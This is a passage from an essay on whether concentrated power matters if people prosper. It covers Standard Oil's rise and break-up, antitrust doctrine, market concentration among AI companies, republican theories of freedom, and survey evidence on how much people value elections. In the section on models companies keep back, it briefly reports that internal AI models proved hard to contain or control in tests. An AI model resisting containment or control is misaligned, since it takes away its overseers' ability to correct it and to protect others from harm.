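A company can also use low prices to drive out competitors. In the early 1890s the price of crude rose by more than half while refined oil became slightly cheaper. Tarbell thought Standard Oil was trying to ruin independent refiners, and wrote that it gave up after two years because it was losing too much money. McGee (1958) called the usual story of monopoly through selective price cuts "logically deficient". A dominant company that sells at a loss loses more than the smaller competitor it is trying to ruin, and it can often buy that competitor instead.

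Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, trace Standard Oil's monopoly to transport, which was difficult for new firms to enter. The railroads had agreed to divide the oil traffic among themselves. Standard Oil enforced the agreement by moving shipments from one line to another whenever a railroad's share drifted from the agreed level, and in return the railroads helped it acquire rival refineries.

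Standard Oil threatened to build a pipeline and take its business away from a local railroad that also carried oil for George Rice, a small refiner in Ohio. The railroad's manager then agreed to carry Standard Oil's barrels for 10 cents each, charge Rice 35 cents, and give Standard Oil 25 cents of what Rice paid. Cato's article defends railroad discounts by arguing that tracks and terminals cost the same whether or not the trains are full, so railroads gave better rates to customers who filled them. This could explain why Standard Oil paid less to ship its own oil, but not why it received money for Rice's. Rice could buy cheap kerosene like everyone else, but he had no say in an agreement that could put him out of business.

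### Sherman's speech and the break-up

Rice's case comes from a speech that Senator John Sherman of Ohio gave on 21 March 1890 in support of the bill that became the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law. Sherman accepted much of what Andreessen says about mass markets. According to the Congressional Record, he praised corporations for bringing "within the reach of millions comforts and luxuries formerly enjoyed by thousands". He thought even a powerful corporation was safe as long as others could form competitors on equal terms.

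He thought trusts were different because they put most of an industry under the control of a few men, or even one. He called this "a kingly prerogative, inconsistent with our form of government", and said that people who would not submit to an emperor should not submit to "an autocrat of trade". He also warned that a trust could set wages without fear of strikes, since it allowed no competitors in its field.

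Sherman argued from prices too. His bill would have banned combinations that tended to raise costs for consumers, and he said that any savings trusts made went to the producers. The fall in kerosene prices fits badly with this claim. But he also quoted a Michigan judge's opinion on the Diamond Match Company, which had taken over 31 factories, nearly all the match factories in the country, and closed all but about 13. The judge said it was "no answer" that the monopoly had reduced the price of matches, because the company could raise it again whenever it liked. One of the company's organisers had testified that prices were high enough to cover the cost of buying out competitors, so the judge may have been granting the point for the sake of argument. The court's chief justice objected on more political grounds, doubting that free government could survive for long if corporations could use so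 much money to control a country's business.

In May 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to dissolve within six months, with only Justice Harlan dissenting, as UPI's *Supreme Court decision breaking up Standard Oil* (1911) reported. Harlan agreed that the company should be broken up but objected to the majority's new rule that only "unreasonable" restraints of trade were illegal.

Cato's article calls the 1911 decision to break up Standard Oil a mistake. By then the company's share of refining had already fallen below 70 percent, as new oil fields opened and competitors such as Texaco, Gulf and Shell grew. The old shareholders owned the 34 successor companies, and Rockefeller's fortune rose from about $300 million to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. The price of gasoline nearly doubled between October 1911 and January 1913, although car ownership was also taking off then.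 Crandall (2016) studied the most important break-ups of this kind and found very little evidence that they increased competition or output or lowered prices, except in the case of AT&T in 1984.

This is good evidence that competitors can weaken even a dominant company. But Standard Oil dominated the industry for more than thirty years, most of a working life for anyone who wanted to refine oil independently.

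The article also gives an example that undercuts its conclusion. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil's Indiana company, developed thermal cracking, which more than doubled the gasoline that refiners could get from a barrel of crude. Executives at headquarters thought it foolhardy to build the equipment at full scale. After the break-up, Indiana's managers went ahead, and other refiners later copied or licensed the process. Cato's article treats this as a lesson about how slowly large organisations adopt new ideas. But it also shows that the break-up dispersed one kind of power, because headquarters could no longer veto a decision about what the industry should try next, even though the shareholders were the same.

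### Bork and the Brandeisians

American lawyers still disagree about whether antitrust law should concern itself with power of this kind. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), Robert Bork argued that courts should consider only consumer welfare, and that Congress had intended this in 1890. He also argued that judges have no principle for weighing lower prices against the independence of small businesses, so a judge who had to do so would decide the case by personal preference. Confusingly, Bork counted the owners of companies as consumers, so by his standard a merger could raise prices and still be acceptable if it saved enough in costs.

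The Supreme Court cited Bork's view of the Sherman Act in 1979, and a consumer welfare standard came to dominate antitrust law. Many lawyers and economists, however, use "consumer welfare" in the narrower sense of benefits to buyers. Under a consumer welfare standard, cheap kerosene would be a strong defence for Standard Oil.

Bork's opponents are called Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, a lawyer and later Supreme Court justice who warned against the "curse of bigness". They think antitrust law should limit private power for much the same reason that constitutions limit public power. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued that Amazon could keep prices low for shoppers while gaining power over businesses that both competed with it and depended on it to reach customers.

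Sherman's speech is hard to reconcile with Bork's claim about what Congress wanted. Sherman complained about prices, but also about kings, unequal opportunity and the treatment of competitors. Other senators then rewrote his bill, and the final Act mentions neither consumer prices nor private power in general. So the history doesn't clearly establish either side's rule, but it does show that concern about private power was part of the case for antitrust law from the beginning.

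Some customers shared this concern. When Tarbell visited Kansas in 1905, she found kerosene users supporting independent oil producers against the company that had made their light cheap. But this isn't clear evidence that they valued independence more than low prices, because Tarbell had told her readers that kerosene should have been even cheaper. The politician William Jennings Bryan had objected more clearly on grounds other than price when he protested in 1899 against dragging every question "down to the low level of dollars and cents".

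Bork was right that such concerns are hard for judges to apply. Brandeis defended manufacturers' right to set minimum retail prices, which protected small shops but could make their customers pay more. A judge with a general duty to reduce private power could do a lot of damage and would also gain a good deal of power.

However, Bork's rule only covers how judges should apply antitrust law. Someone can accept it and still want Congress to limit private power by other means, such as taxes, railroad regulation or limits on political spending. Cheap kerosene is good evidence that Standard Oil's customers gained, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have been able to make a railroad charge its competitor extra.

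### Competition between AI companies

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable AI models would tend towards natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, this means that

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

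AI seems to fit the description of a natural monopoly, because training a model is expensive while each answer costs little. If training costs *F* and each answer costs *c*, one company can supply *Q* answers for *F* + *cQ*, but two companies that each train a model would together spend 2*F* + *cQ* to supply the same number.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues in response that *F* is small compared with the size of the market. It suggests that training one of OpenAI's recent models may have cost about $1 billion, while running its models cost perhaps $5 billion a year and revenue exceeded $10 billion. On those figures, a second company that repeated the training would raise the total cost by only about a sixth, which is wasteful but hardly enough to keep competitors out.

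They also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI's GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million, excluding the research that made the saving possible. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Goldstein and Salib compare this to railroads. If the cost of laying track in the nineteenth century had halved every eight months, the first railroad would soon have faced competitors who had paid far less for their lines.

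Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns. In an early estimate, a language model's prediction error was proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the error by only about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). By this measure, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would not be far behind. But a small improvement in prediction can make a large difference to the tasks a model can complete, so customers may still care a great deal about the gap.

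Social networks tend towards monopoly because each new user makes them more useful to the others. Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI works the same way. Companies now improve models largely by training them on hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and this depends more on good problems than on data from users. Google's history supports their view. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had far more money and computers than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

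Much of the evidence from late 2026 also favours Andreessen. More than a billion people use AI. Prices have fallen quickly. Goldstein and Salib note that GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens (word fragments) in August 2025, an eighth of the price of o3, a less capable model from earlier that year. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied Anthropic's on Epoch's capabilities index. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage, and Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* says that lasting market power in AI "remain[s] elusive".

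But an industry can be competitive and still very powerful. Goldstein and Salib imagine that the world economy grows by 10 percent a year until 2045, reaching about $672 trillion, and that four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Intense competition holds their profit margins to 1 percent, like those of grocery stores. Each company makes $100 billion, no more than the most profitable technology companies make today, and wealth may be less unequal than it is now. Yet Goldstein and Salib call these companies "immensely powerful". Competition has removed the companies' excess profits, but the four still carry out about 6 percent of the world's economic activity.

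Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* argues that companies controlling such infrastructure can favour their own products over those of customers who depend on it. Someone who dislikes one AI model can switch to another, but most of the leading models run on chips made by one company, TSMC of Taiwan. Close competition between models therefore doesn't show that control is dispersed across the industry.

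Computing costs may also be rising faster than revenue can easily support. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Much of this will pay for serving customers, so not all of it is a cost of entering the market. But a newcomer competing for the same customers would need chips and electricity on a similar scale.

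### Models that companies keep back

The price comparisons and capability rankings cover publicly available models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, these models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. If the report is right, two public models can be equally capable while both are far behind the models their makers use.

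Customers don't all get the same version of a public model either. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic described two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic decides which ones get it. Andreessen's prediction is correct to the extent that everyone can buy the technology, but the company still controls who gets all of its abilities.

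Keeping a model internal matters more if it helps to build the next one. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up its research. He thought AI might be only a year or two from building its next generation by itself. In November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

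Even if followers stay only some months behind, the gap in ability can grow. Suppose a rival always trails the leader by six months. If the leader starts to improve twice as fast, those six months contain twice as much progress, so the gap doubles. For some uses, such as finding security flaws before anyone else does, a delay of a few months could be decisive.

Faster research doesn't necessarily favour the leader, though. Competitors can also use AI in their research, and they can train on answers from a rival's public model. The leader gains most if it keeps its best research model to itself, because competitors then can't use it or learn from its answers. Goldstein and Salib's examples of catching up mostly come from a period when companies sold their best models to the public soon after developing them.

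### Restricting access for safety

Companies may have good reasons to restrict access. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software helps the bank fix them and helps thieves get in. Selling it to everyone at once also disperses the power to do harm. Giving it first to the people who maintain important software lets them repair some flaws before attackers can find them. Open-weight release is especially hard to justify for a very dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies. Goldstein and Salib, who oppose antitrust action against AI companies, still want governments to regulate risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

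Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he wants to counter them by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. He is suspicious of special safety rules because established companies can support them to keep competitors out. He compares these companies to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere reformers campaigned for it. His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a particular danger is invented. Anthropic's policy for Mythos follows part of his advice, since it gives the less restricted version to people working on defence.

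A restriction can be justified and still increase the power of the company that imposes it. With explosives, the manufacturer doesn't usually decide alone who may have them. Governments issue licences with published conditions, and people can often appeal against a refusal. AI companies could keep the same safeguards while an outside body set the conditions for access and heard complaints. This would move some power to that body, which would therefore need limits of its own.

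Keeping a model entirely internal is harder to defend as a safety measure. The company's staff can misuse it, and a model that is difficult to control may cause harm inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

### What fortunes measure

Amodei puts Rockefeller's fortune at about 2 percent of American output. By the same calculation, Musk's trillion dollars would be a little over 3 percent. Such fortunes may buy political influence, but they are a poor measure of control over an industry.

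Rockefeller's fortune shows that wealth is a poor measure of control. In 1911, when Standard Oil was still whole, his $300 million was less than 1 percent of American output. By 1913, after the Supreme Court had broken up the company, he had over $900 million, a little over 2 percent of that year's output of about $39 billion. If wealth measured control, the breakup would have made him more than twice as powerful. Companies can also have enormous influence with modest profits, as the AI companies do in Goldstein and Salib's scenario.

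### Telling a temporary lead from lasting control

To show lasting control, we would need evidence that the same one or two companies stayed ahead for years, counting internal models as well as released ones, while well-funded competitors tried and failed to catch up. Having the best model for a few months shows only a temporary lead. High profit margins would be further evidence of lasting control if they persisted after competitors released models of similar quality. Before then, they would be weak evidence, since any successful inventor may earn high profits for a while.

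It also matters what happens to people a company refuses to sell to. An AI company has little power over a business that can switch to another model within weeks at little cost. But if the company can ruin a competitor by cutting off access, that competitor is in much the same position as Rice. The same test applies to chips and cloud computing. New AI companies might raise enough money to buy them and still find that established companies had reserved the supply.

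The best test of whether a restriction is really for safety is whether it ends once the safety reason is gone. Suppose a company restricts a model because the model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and a year later free open-weight models can find the same flaws. Keeping the restriction would then do little for safety, and we should suspect that it mainly protects the company's position. The safety explanation would be more convincing if the company widened access as defences improved.

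Outsiders can measure public prices and test public models, but they need the companies' help to learn how far ahead the internal models are. METR saw internal data at Anthropic, which is much better than relying on the company's word. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may be a sound reason, but the redactions prevent competitors, customers and most of the public from checking how large the lead is.

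## Whether unaccountable power harms people who are well off

Even if a few companies gained lasting control of AI, they might treat everyone well. According to premise 3, it would then matter little who held power. Writers since the Roman republic have discussed a similar case, that of a slave with a kind master. The law lets him whip her, sell her or lock her up whenever he likes, but he never does. She eats well, chooses her own work and friends, and lives to old age.

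Almost everyone today thinks something is wrong with her situation, but they disagree about what. The answer matters for premise 3 because people whose comfort depended on the discretion of AI's owners could be in a similar position, though nobody would call them slaves.

### Freedom under a kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) that a slave is unfree because her master could interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. Pettit calls this power domination and defines freedom as its absence.

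Pettit's definition of freedom builds on two older ones. Thomas Hobbes thought people were free if nothing stopped them from doing what they wanted. Isaiah Berlin objected that prisoners could then free themselves by learning to like prison. He concluded that freedom requires open doors, including doors that a person has no wish to go through. Pettit adds that nobody else may have the power to shut those doors at will, because anyone who walked through one would then do so only with that person's permission.

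The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* article gives two more cases. In the first, the slave learns to read her master's moods and keep him happy, so he interferes less and less. If freedom is just the absence of interference, she becomes freer as she gets better at pleasing him, which seems wrong. In the second, an empire rules a colony but mostly neglects it. The colonists rebel, win, and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. By the same standard, independence has made them less free. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that if the English could make the American colonists pay one penny, they could also make them pay their last.

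A defender of premise 3 might accept all this but reply that freedom in Pettit's sense isn't worth much to people who are comfortable. Pettit thinks it is worth a great deal, because people who depend on someone's goodwill have reason to flatter that person and watch what they say. His test for this freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

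Large fortunes can pass this test. Pettit accepts that some people will travel by private plane or yacht and others won't. He could therefore agree with McKenna that other people's riches don't concern us unless they give someone power over important choices, such as what we say, where we live and what work we do. An employer who can fire people for their political opinions has that kind of power even if he never uses it.

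Governments have this power too, since they can tax and imprison people. Pettit proposes that citizens share control of the government equally, through elections, courts, independent media and a readiness to protest. People who dislike a law can then see the result as bad luck, because they had as much influence as anyone else. People under a ruler they can't influence don't have that reason to accept his decisions.

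### Standing as an equal

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that equality is mainly about how people relate to each other, and only secondarily about how much each person has. *Freedom And Equality*, emptywheel's blog post on one of her later essays, sets out three kinds of freedom she distinguishes. People have negative freedom if nobody interferes with them, positive freedom if they have many good opportunities, and republican freedom if nobody has arbitrary and unaccountable power over them. If the prosperity argument is right, people would have a great deal of positive freedom, and a kind ruler would add negative freedom. They would still lack republican freedom, and statistics on income, health and leisure would not show its loss.

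In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that Pettit has misidentified the problem. Kolodny thinks people object to being someone else's inferior, which can happen even when no one has the power to interfere with them, for instance when a society shows one caste less respect than another. He also thinks that unequal power is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. A football referee, for example, has power over the players only during the match and only over the game.

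In Kolodny's account, a powerful person makes a weaker one his inferior only if he uses his power or welcomes having it, or if the weaker person submits to it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies that this standard is too lenient on kindly masters. His example is Torvald and Nora, the husband and wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If Torvald means well and even regrets the power the law gives him over Nora, Kolodny's standard may imply that her problem is solved, although the law hasn't changed.

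The criticism is fair, but Kolodny's objection would still apply to most real masters. He considers it a kind of submission to be grateful to powerful people for not using their power. If a few men owned the galaxies and ordinary people lived well, many ordinary people would probably be grateful to the owners.

Kolodny and Pettit also disagree about organisations. Kolodny thinks a person can rank below another person but not below a company or a state, so someone who depended on an AI company could object only to ranking below the people who run it. Pettit thinks the company itself can dominate her. His view seems better suited to a large organisation whose decisions come from its procedures, with no particular person in charge.

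### Political freedom as part of being well off

Anderson and Kolodny think equal standing matters in addition to welfare. The economist Amartya Sen challenges premise 3 differently, by questioning what it means to be better off. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he describes development as an expansion of the freedoms that people have reason to value. These include taking part in politics, as well as being able to eat enough, read and avoid early death. Sen says that even a very rich person is deprived of something if she can't speak freely or take part in public decisions.

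Sen also thinks political freedom helps protect people's other freedoms, most famously by preventing famine, and that people need open discussion to work out what their needs are. But his first point doesn't depend on these benefits. If he is right, we can't judge whether AI has left people better off from their consumption and lifespan alone.

Toure and Casas Zamora (2025), in *What Democracy Means for a Society's Bottom Line*, similarly call development a matter of "expanding human freedom and agency". They add that democracies make up 27 of the top 30 countries in the United Nations' ranking of human development. This second claim is about what tends to accompany democracy, and it could be false even if political freedom is valuable in itself. In its account of AI, 80,000 Hours lists having "no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives and futures" as a harm to most people, separate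 from the tyranny that might follow.

Sen's view still allows trade-offs. If political freedom is one of several parts of a good life, a large enough gain in health or income could outweigh its loss. He gives us a reason to reject the claim that power is irrelevant, but not the weaker claim that the gains from AI would be worth the loss of political freedom.

### Judging power by its results

Welfarists think that all that ultimately matters is how well people's lives go. They can ask Pettit to compare two societies in which everyone has the same experiences, friendships, achievements and length of life. In one, a ruler could interfere at will but never does, and in the other, nobody has that power. It is hard to say whose life goes worse under the ruler. If nobody's does, welfarists have no objection to the ruler's power.

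The welfarists' case is even stronger when sharing power would leave people worse off. Suppose a single ruler would approve a new vaccine in a week, while an elected assembly would take a year, and 100,000 people would die during the delay. Anyone who preferred the assembly purely because it gives people equal standing would be asking those 100,000 to die for that standing. Welfarists can also explain why the kindly master seems troubling. Real masters were often cruel, so we have good reason to distrust unchecked power, and we still distrust it when a philosopher tells us that this master never does harm.

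Richard Arneson applies similar reasoning to government in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004). A vote gives people some power over others, and Arneson thinks nobody has a basic right to such power. He sees it as more like the authority of parents, which most people accept because children generally do better with it. He supports democracy only where it produces better results than the alternatives.

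But the vaccine example leaves out another option. The assembly could let a health agency make quick decisions while keeping the power to overrule it, much as Congress lets the Federal Reserve set interest rates. The parents' authority also has limits, because courts can remove a child from cruel parents.

Welfarism also supports premise 3 less than one might expect, because living standards are only part of how well a life goes. Someone can have a good income, good health and plenty of leisure and still be afraid of offending the people in charge. Some welfarists think people's lives go better when they get what they want, so on their view anyone who wants a say in government and loses it is already worse off. Others count only how people feel, and would object only if the loss made someone unhappy. A welfarist could therefore reject premise 3 without accepting Pettit's or Anderson's views.

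### How likely the master is to interfere

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think we can explain what is wrong with the kindly master without a new definition of freedom. As Moen explains, they consider a person free to do something as long as nobody prevents her from doing it, so someone else's power does not by itself make her unfree.

But a master's power can remove combinations of options. The slave could insult her master today, or go to market tomorrow, but she probably couldn't do both, because he would lock her up after the insult. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy*, a conference paper, explains that for Carter and Kramer unfreedom consists in losing "options or sets of options", so a master can make someone unfree without threatening anyone. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) asks whether domination, as Pettit understands it, is the same as this loss of options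 or only tends to occur with it.

According to Carter and Shnayderman's *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, liberals count constraints that are more or less probable, while republicans such as Pettit count the mere possibility of constraint. On the liberal view, how much freedom a slave loses depends on how likely her master is to punish her, and Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer accept this consequence. Republicans find it unsatisfactory because they think we should aim to reduce the master's power over her, and improving his character doesn't do that.

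Unchecked power can be risky even when abuse is unlikely in any given year. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that a slave's master or his heir turns cruel, the chance that it happens within 50 years is about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). A slave planning her own life or her children's would have good reason to worry, even if her master had never hurt anyone.

### Simpson's three masters

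Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody could ever have the freedom Pettit describes. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower the slave together, though none could alone. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse to help, the slave is clearly at the mercy of those two, since either could change his mind. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds before they could overpower the slave, but the slave still relies on their goodwill and would still be wise to flatter them.

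Simpson thinks everybody is in this position, even kings and presidents, because enough of the people around them could always join forces against them. Courts and police don't solve the problem, since the people who run them could join in too.

Pettit can't simply deny that people who haven't yet organised have power, because his own theory relies on it. He says that citizens control their government partly because enough of them could rise up together. Simpson replies that if citizens have this power, they could also use it against any individual, and if they don't, nothing stops the government from dominating them.

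In his 2026 paper, Pettit answers that a group with the power to act differs from people who might become such a group. Suppose someone walks into a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows the others would back him up, they already dominate the newcomer. Pettit thinks they do not yet dominate anyone if each is unaware that the others are hostile too. In the 2024 chapter, he argues that citizens who are ready to resist their government pose no such threat to individuals, because they could win general support only for complaints against the government.

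Pettit's distinction is thin, since a single remark could turn a café of isolated racists into a mob. Mobs that attack individuals have also had plenty of support. Simpson gives the example of Indian villages where people lynched Dalits, once called "Untouchables", for taking water from a shared well. He seems right that no institution can make anyone completely safe from other people. He concludes that freedom depends on citizens' good character as well as good institutions.

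But one master can still be worse than many neighbours. Suppose each of the three masters has a 10 percent chance of turning cruel, independently of the others. A slave with one all-powerful master faces a 10 percent risk of harm. If it takes at least two of the three to do harm, the risk is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent, and it falls further if more people must turn cruel together. Hatred spreads from person to person, so the real difference would be smaller. Still, Carter and Kramer could prefer dispersed power because it lowers the risk of harm, without accepting Pettit's definition of freedom.

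### Four changes to the example

Jake Zuehl notes, in a passage Pettit quotes, that slavery is a confusing test case because it is wrong for so many reasons at once. It is easier to see where the views differ if we change one thing about the master at a time.

| The master | Pettit | Kolodny | Carter and Kramer | Welfarists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts enforce limits on him | She is still unfree unless the subjects share control of the law | The limits make her position less objectionable | She is freer if he is less likely to interfere | Good if her life improves |
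| His subjects can dismiss him | They are free if they share control equally | They may be his equals | They are freer if he is less likely to interfere | Good if they choose well |
| He is certain to stay kind | She is unfree unless he is incapable of cruelty | It depends how they regard his power | His power costs her no freedom | No harm |
| She agreed to his rule | She is free only if she keeps control | Still objectionable unless she can easily leave | Her agreement alone changes nothing | Her agreement is evidence that she expected to benefit |

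Republican philosophers disagree about whether legal limits are enough to stop power from being arbitrary. Frank Lovett thinks they are, if the rules are effective and publicly known. Pettit also wants the people subject to the power to share in controlling it, so he would be less impressed by good rules that the masters had written for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community whose known and non-arbitrary rules regulate life in the tiniest detail. Nobody there is at anyone's mercy, but few people would want to live there, so freedom from domination can't be the only kind of freedom worth having.

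A master whom the subjects can dismiss is much like an elected official. But no subject can dismiss him alone, and a majority might keep him because he is cruel only to a minority. This is why Pettit wants courts and protected rights as well as elections. Arneson would ask whether the subjects tend to dismiss bad masters and keep good ones.

The views differ most over a master who is certain to stay kind. In a passage Simpson quotes, Pettit says that even a sincere belief that interference is wrong does not remove domination, since the master might still act out of malice or weakness of will. On his account, only an outside check or an inner obstacle as disabling as a phobia removes it. Pettit can therefore agree that the slave is not at the master's mercy if the master is literally unable to be cruel. He still objects if the master could be cruel but will always choose to be kind, though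 it is hard to see how anybody could know this about a ruler and all his successors.

Someone who consents to another person's power keeps control only if she can later take that power back. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can frustrate her wishes tonight, but he does so on her instructions, and she can have the key back tomorrow. Someone who permanently signs herself over to a master has no such control, however freely she signed, and her children never consented at all.

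If the results are equally good, everyone discussed here has some reason to prefer a master whom the subjects can dismiss to one who has merely been kind so far. They disagree about how much prosperity it would be worth giving up for the power to dismiss a master.

### What people say they would trade

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, put a version of this question to about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each person saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies differed at random in whether they had free elections and a public health system, whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead, how unequal incomes were, and how much the average person and the respondent would earn. Respondents often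 had to give up something else to choose democracy, whereas people can easily say they support it when they don't have to give up anything.

Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the ratings. Among Americans, free elections raised a society's rating about 2.2 times as much as extra personal income equal to the national average. They therefore estimate that Americans would need an extra 219 percent of average income to accept a society without free elections. Someone with an average income would need it to slightly more than triple. The table gives the extra income people would need in exchange for each feature, as a share of their country's average.

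| Feature given up | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health system | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Effort mattering more than connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| More equal incomes | 2% | 40% | 1% |

Brazilians and Americans would give up a great deal for elections, but almost nothing for a society where the highest income was 4 times the lowest instead of 16 times. This is relevant to Thompson's suggestion that the remaining worry about AI's owners is envy.

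The researchers also used the answers to predict how people would vote if they had to choose between a society with free elections and one without. About three-quarters would choose the one with elections if everything else were equal. A majority of people in Brazil and France would choose the society without elections only if its incomes were about 400 percent higher. In the United States, its incomes would have to be about 500 percent higher.

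Respondents never saw offers near that large. Their imagined incomes ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so the biggest difference was 45 percent of average income. The table's estimates for giving up elections extrapolate from these results to sums roughly four or five times as large. They may be too low, because extra money usually matters less as people get richer, or too high, because respondents could pay little attention to a small difference in income but immediately notice a lack of elections.

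In 2025, the same researchers ran an eight-country study that offered respondents a much wider range of incomes. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) gives three different figures for the value Americans place on free elections, at about one, two and three times average income. The first fits the other results best, because free elections made Americans roughly 25 percentage points more likely to choose a society, and extra income equal to the average made them 20 to 30 points more likely to.

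Elsewhere, free elections added 49 points in Argentina, but only 15 in Singapore, 10 in urban India and 9 in urban China. Chinese respondents would give up free elections for between a quarter and a third of an average income. Urban Indians valued them hardly more than urban Chinese did, even though India holds competitive elections. The Chinese figure could reflect people learning to want less of what they can't have, but that wouldn't explain the Indian one.

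Respondents generally demanded more money to give up elections when their income in the imagined society was already high. Elections mattered about as much to them at high incomes as at low ones, but an extra dollar mattered less. So if AI makes people rich, each further gain in income may do less to make up for losing a say in government.

These results count against the claim that people don't care who holds power as long as they live well, but they don't show whether people care about power for its own sake. The surveys specified incomes and health care but not censorship, torture or fair trials, and a sensible respondent would expect a government that nobody can vote out to behave worse in these respects. Welfarists could want elections for that reason alone. To find out whether people object to unelected rulers who behave well or just doubt that they will keep doing so, researchers would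 have to ask about a society where good behaviour was guaranteed, and many respondents wouldn't believe the guarantee.

We also cannot learn from a survey whether people's preferences are good. Berlin's prisoner might sincerely say he was content, and Pettit would still call him unfree. The surveys covered only elections, and citizens can vote freely in a country where a company has unaccountable power over their work.

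Treating free elections as something with a price is also a problem, because people can't sell them individually as they sell their labour. If a majority accepted money to give up free elections, those who would have refused any sum would lose their vote too.

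## Rich societies whose citizens lack political power

The people in those surveys chose between imaginary societies, but more than a billion people live in real countries where incomes have risen greatly while citizens have had little or no say in who governs them. These countries are the best historical evidence for premise 3, that it matters little who holds power if most people end up better off.

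The table compares three of them with Norway, an oil producer with an elected government. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* scores countries from 0 to 100 on political rights and civil liberties. The scores for Norway and Saudi Arabia are from this edition, and those for Singapore and China are from the previous edition.

| Country | Output per person | Life expectancy | Freedom score |
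|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $100,000 | 83 | 99 |
| Singapore | $150,000 | 84 | 48 |
| Saudi Arabia | $70,000 | 79 | 9 |
| China | $27,000 | 78 | 9 |

The output figures are approximate, for 2024, and adjusted for local prices. They overstate what people can consume in Singapore, where foreign companies earn much of the profit, and in Saudi Arabia, where the state controls the oil income. But life expectancy isn't distorted in this way, and Singaporeans live slightly longer than Norwegians.

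### The Gulf monarchies

Before oil, most people on the Arabian Peninsula were poor and few could read. In 1960, Saudi life expectancy was still between 40 and 50 years. Saudi citizens now pay no tax on their wages, get free schooling and health care, and often work for the government. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, most working citizens have government jobs.

Saudis don't elect anybody at the national level. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* gives the country 1 out of 40 for political rights and lists oil-funded public spending, surveillance and the punishment of dissent among the monarchy's ways of keeping power. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the country had executed at least 322 people in 2025 by early December, a record, after trials that were probably unfair. In June the state executed a journalist, Turki al-Jasser.

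Oil doesn't by itself make rulers generous. Oman began exporting it in 1967, but Sultan Said bin Taimur refused to share the money. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) uses British diplomatic records to work out what changed. The sultan's 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He thought schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

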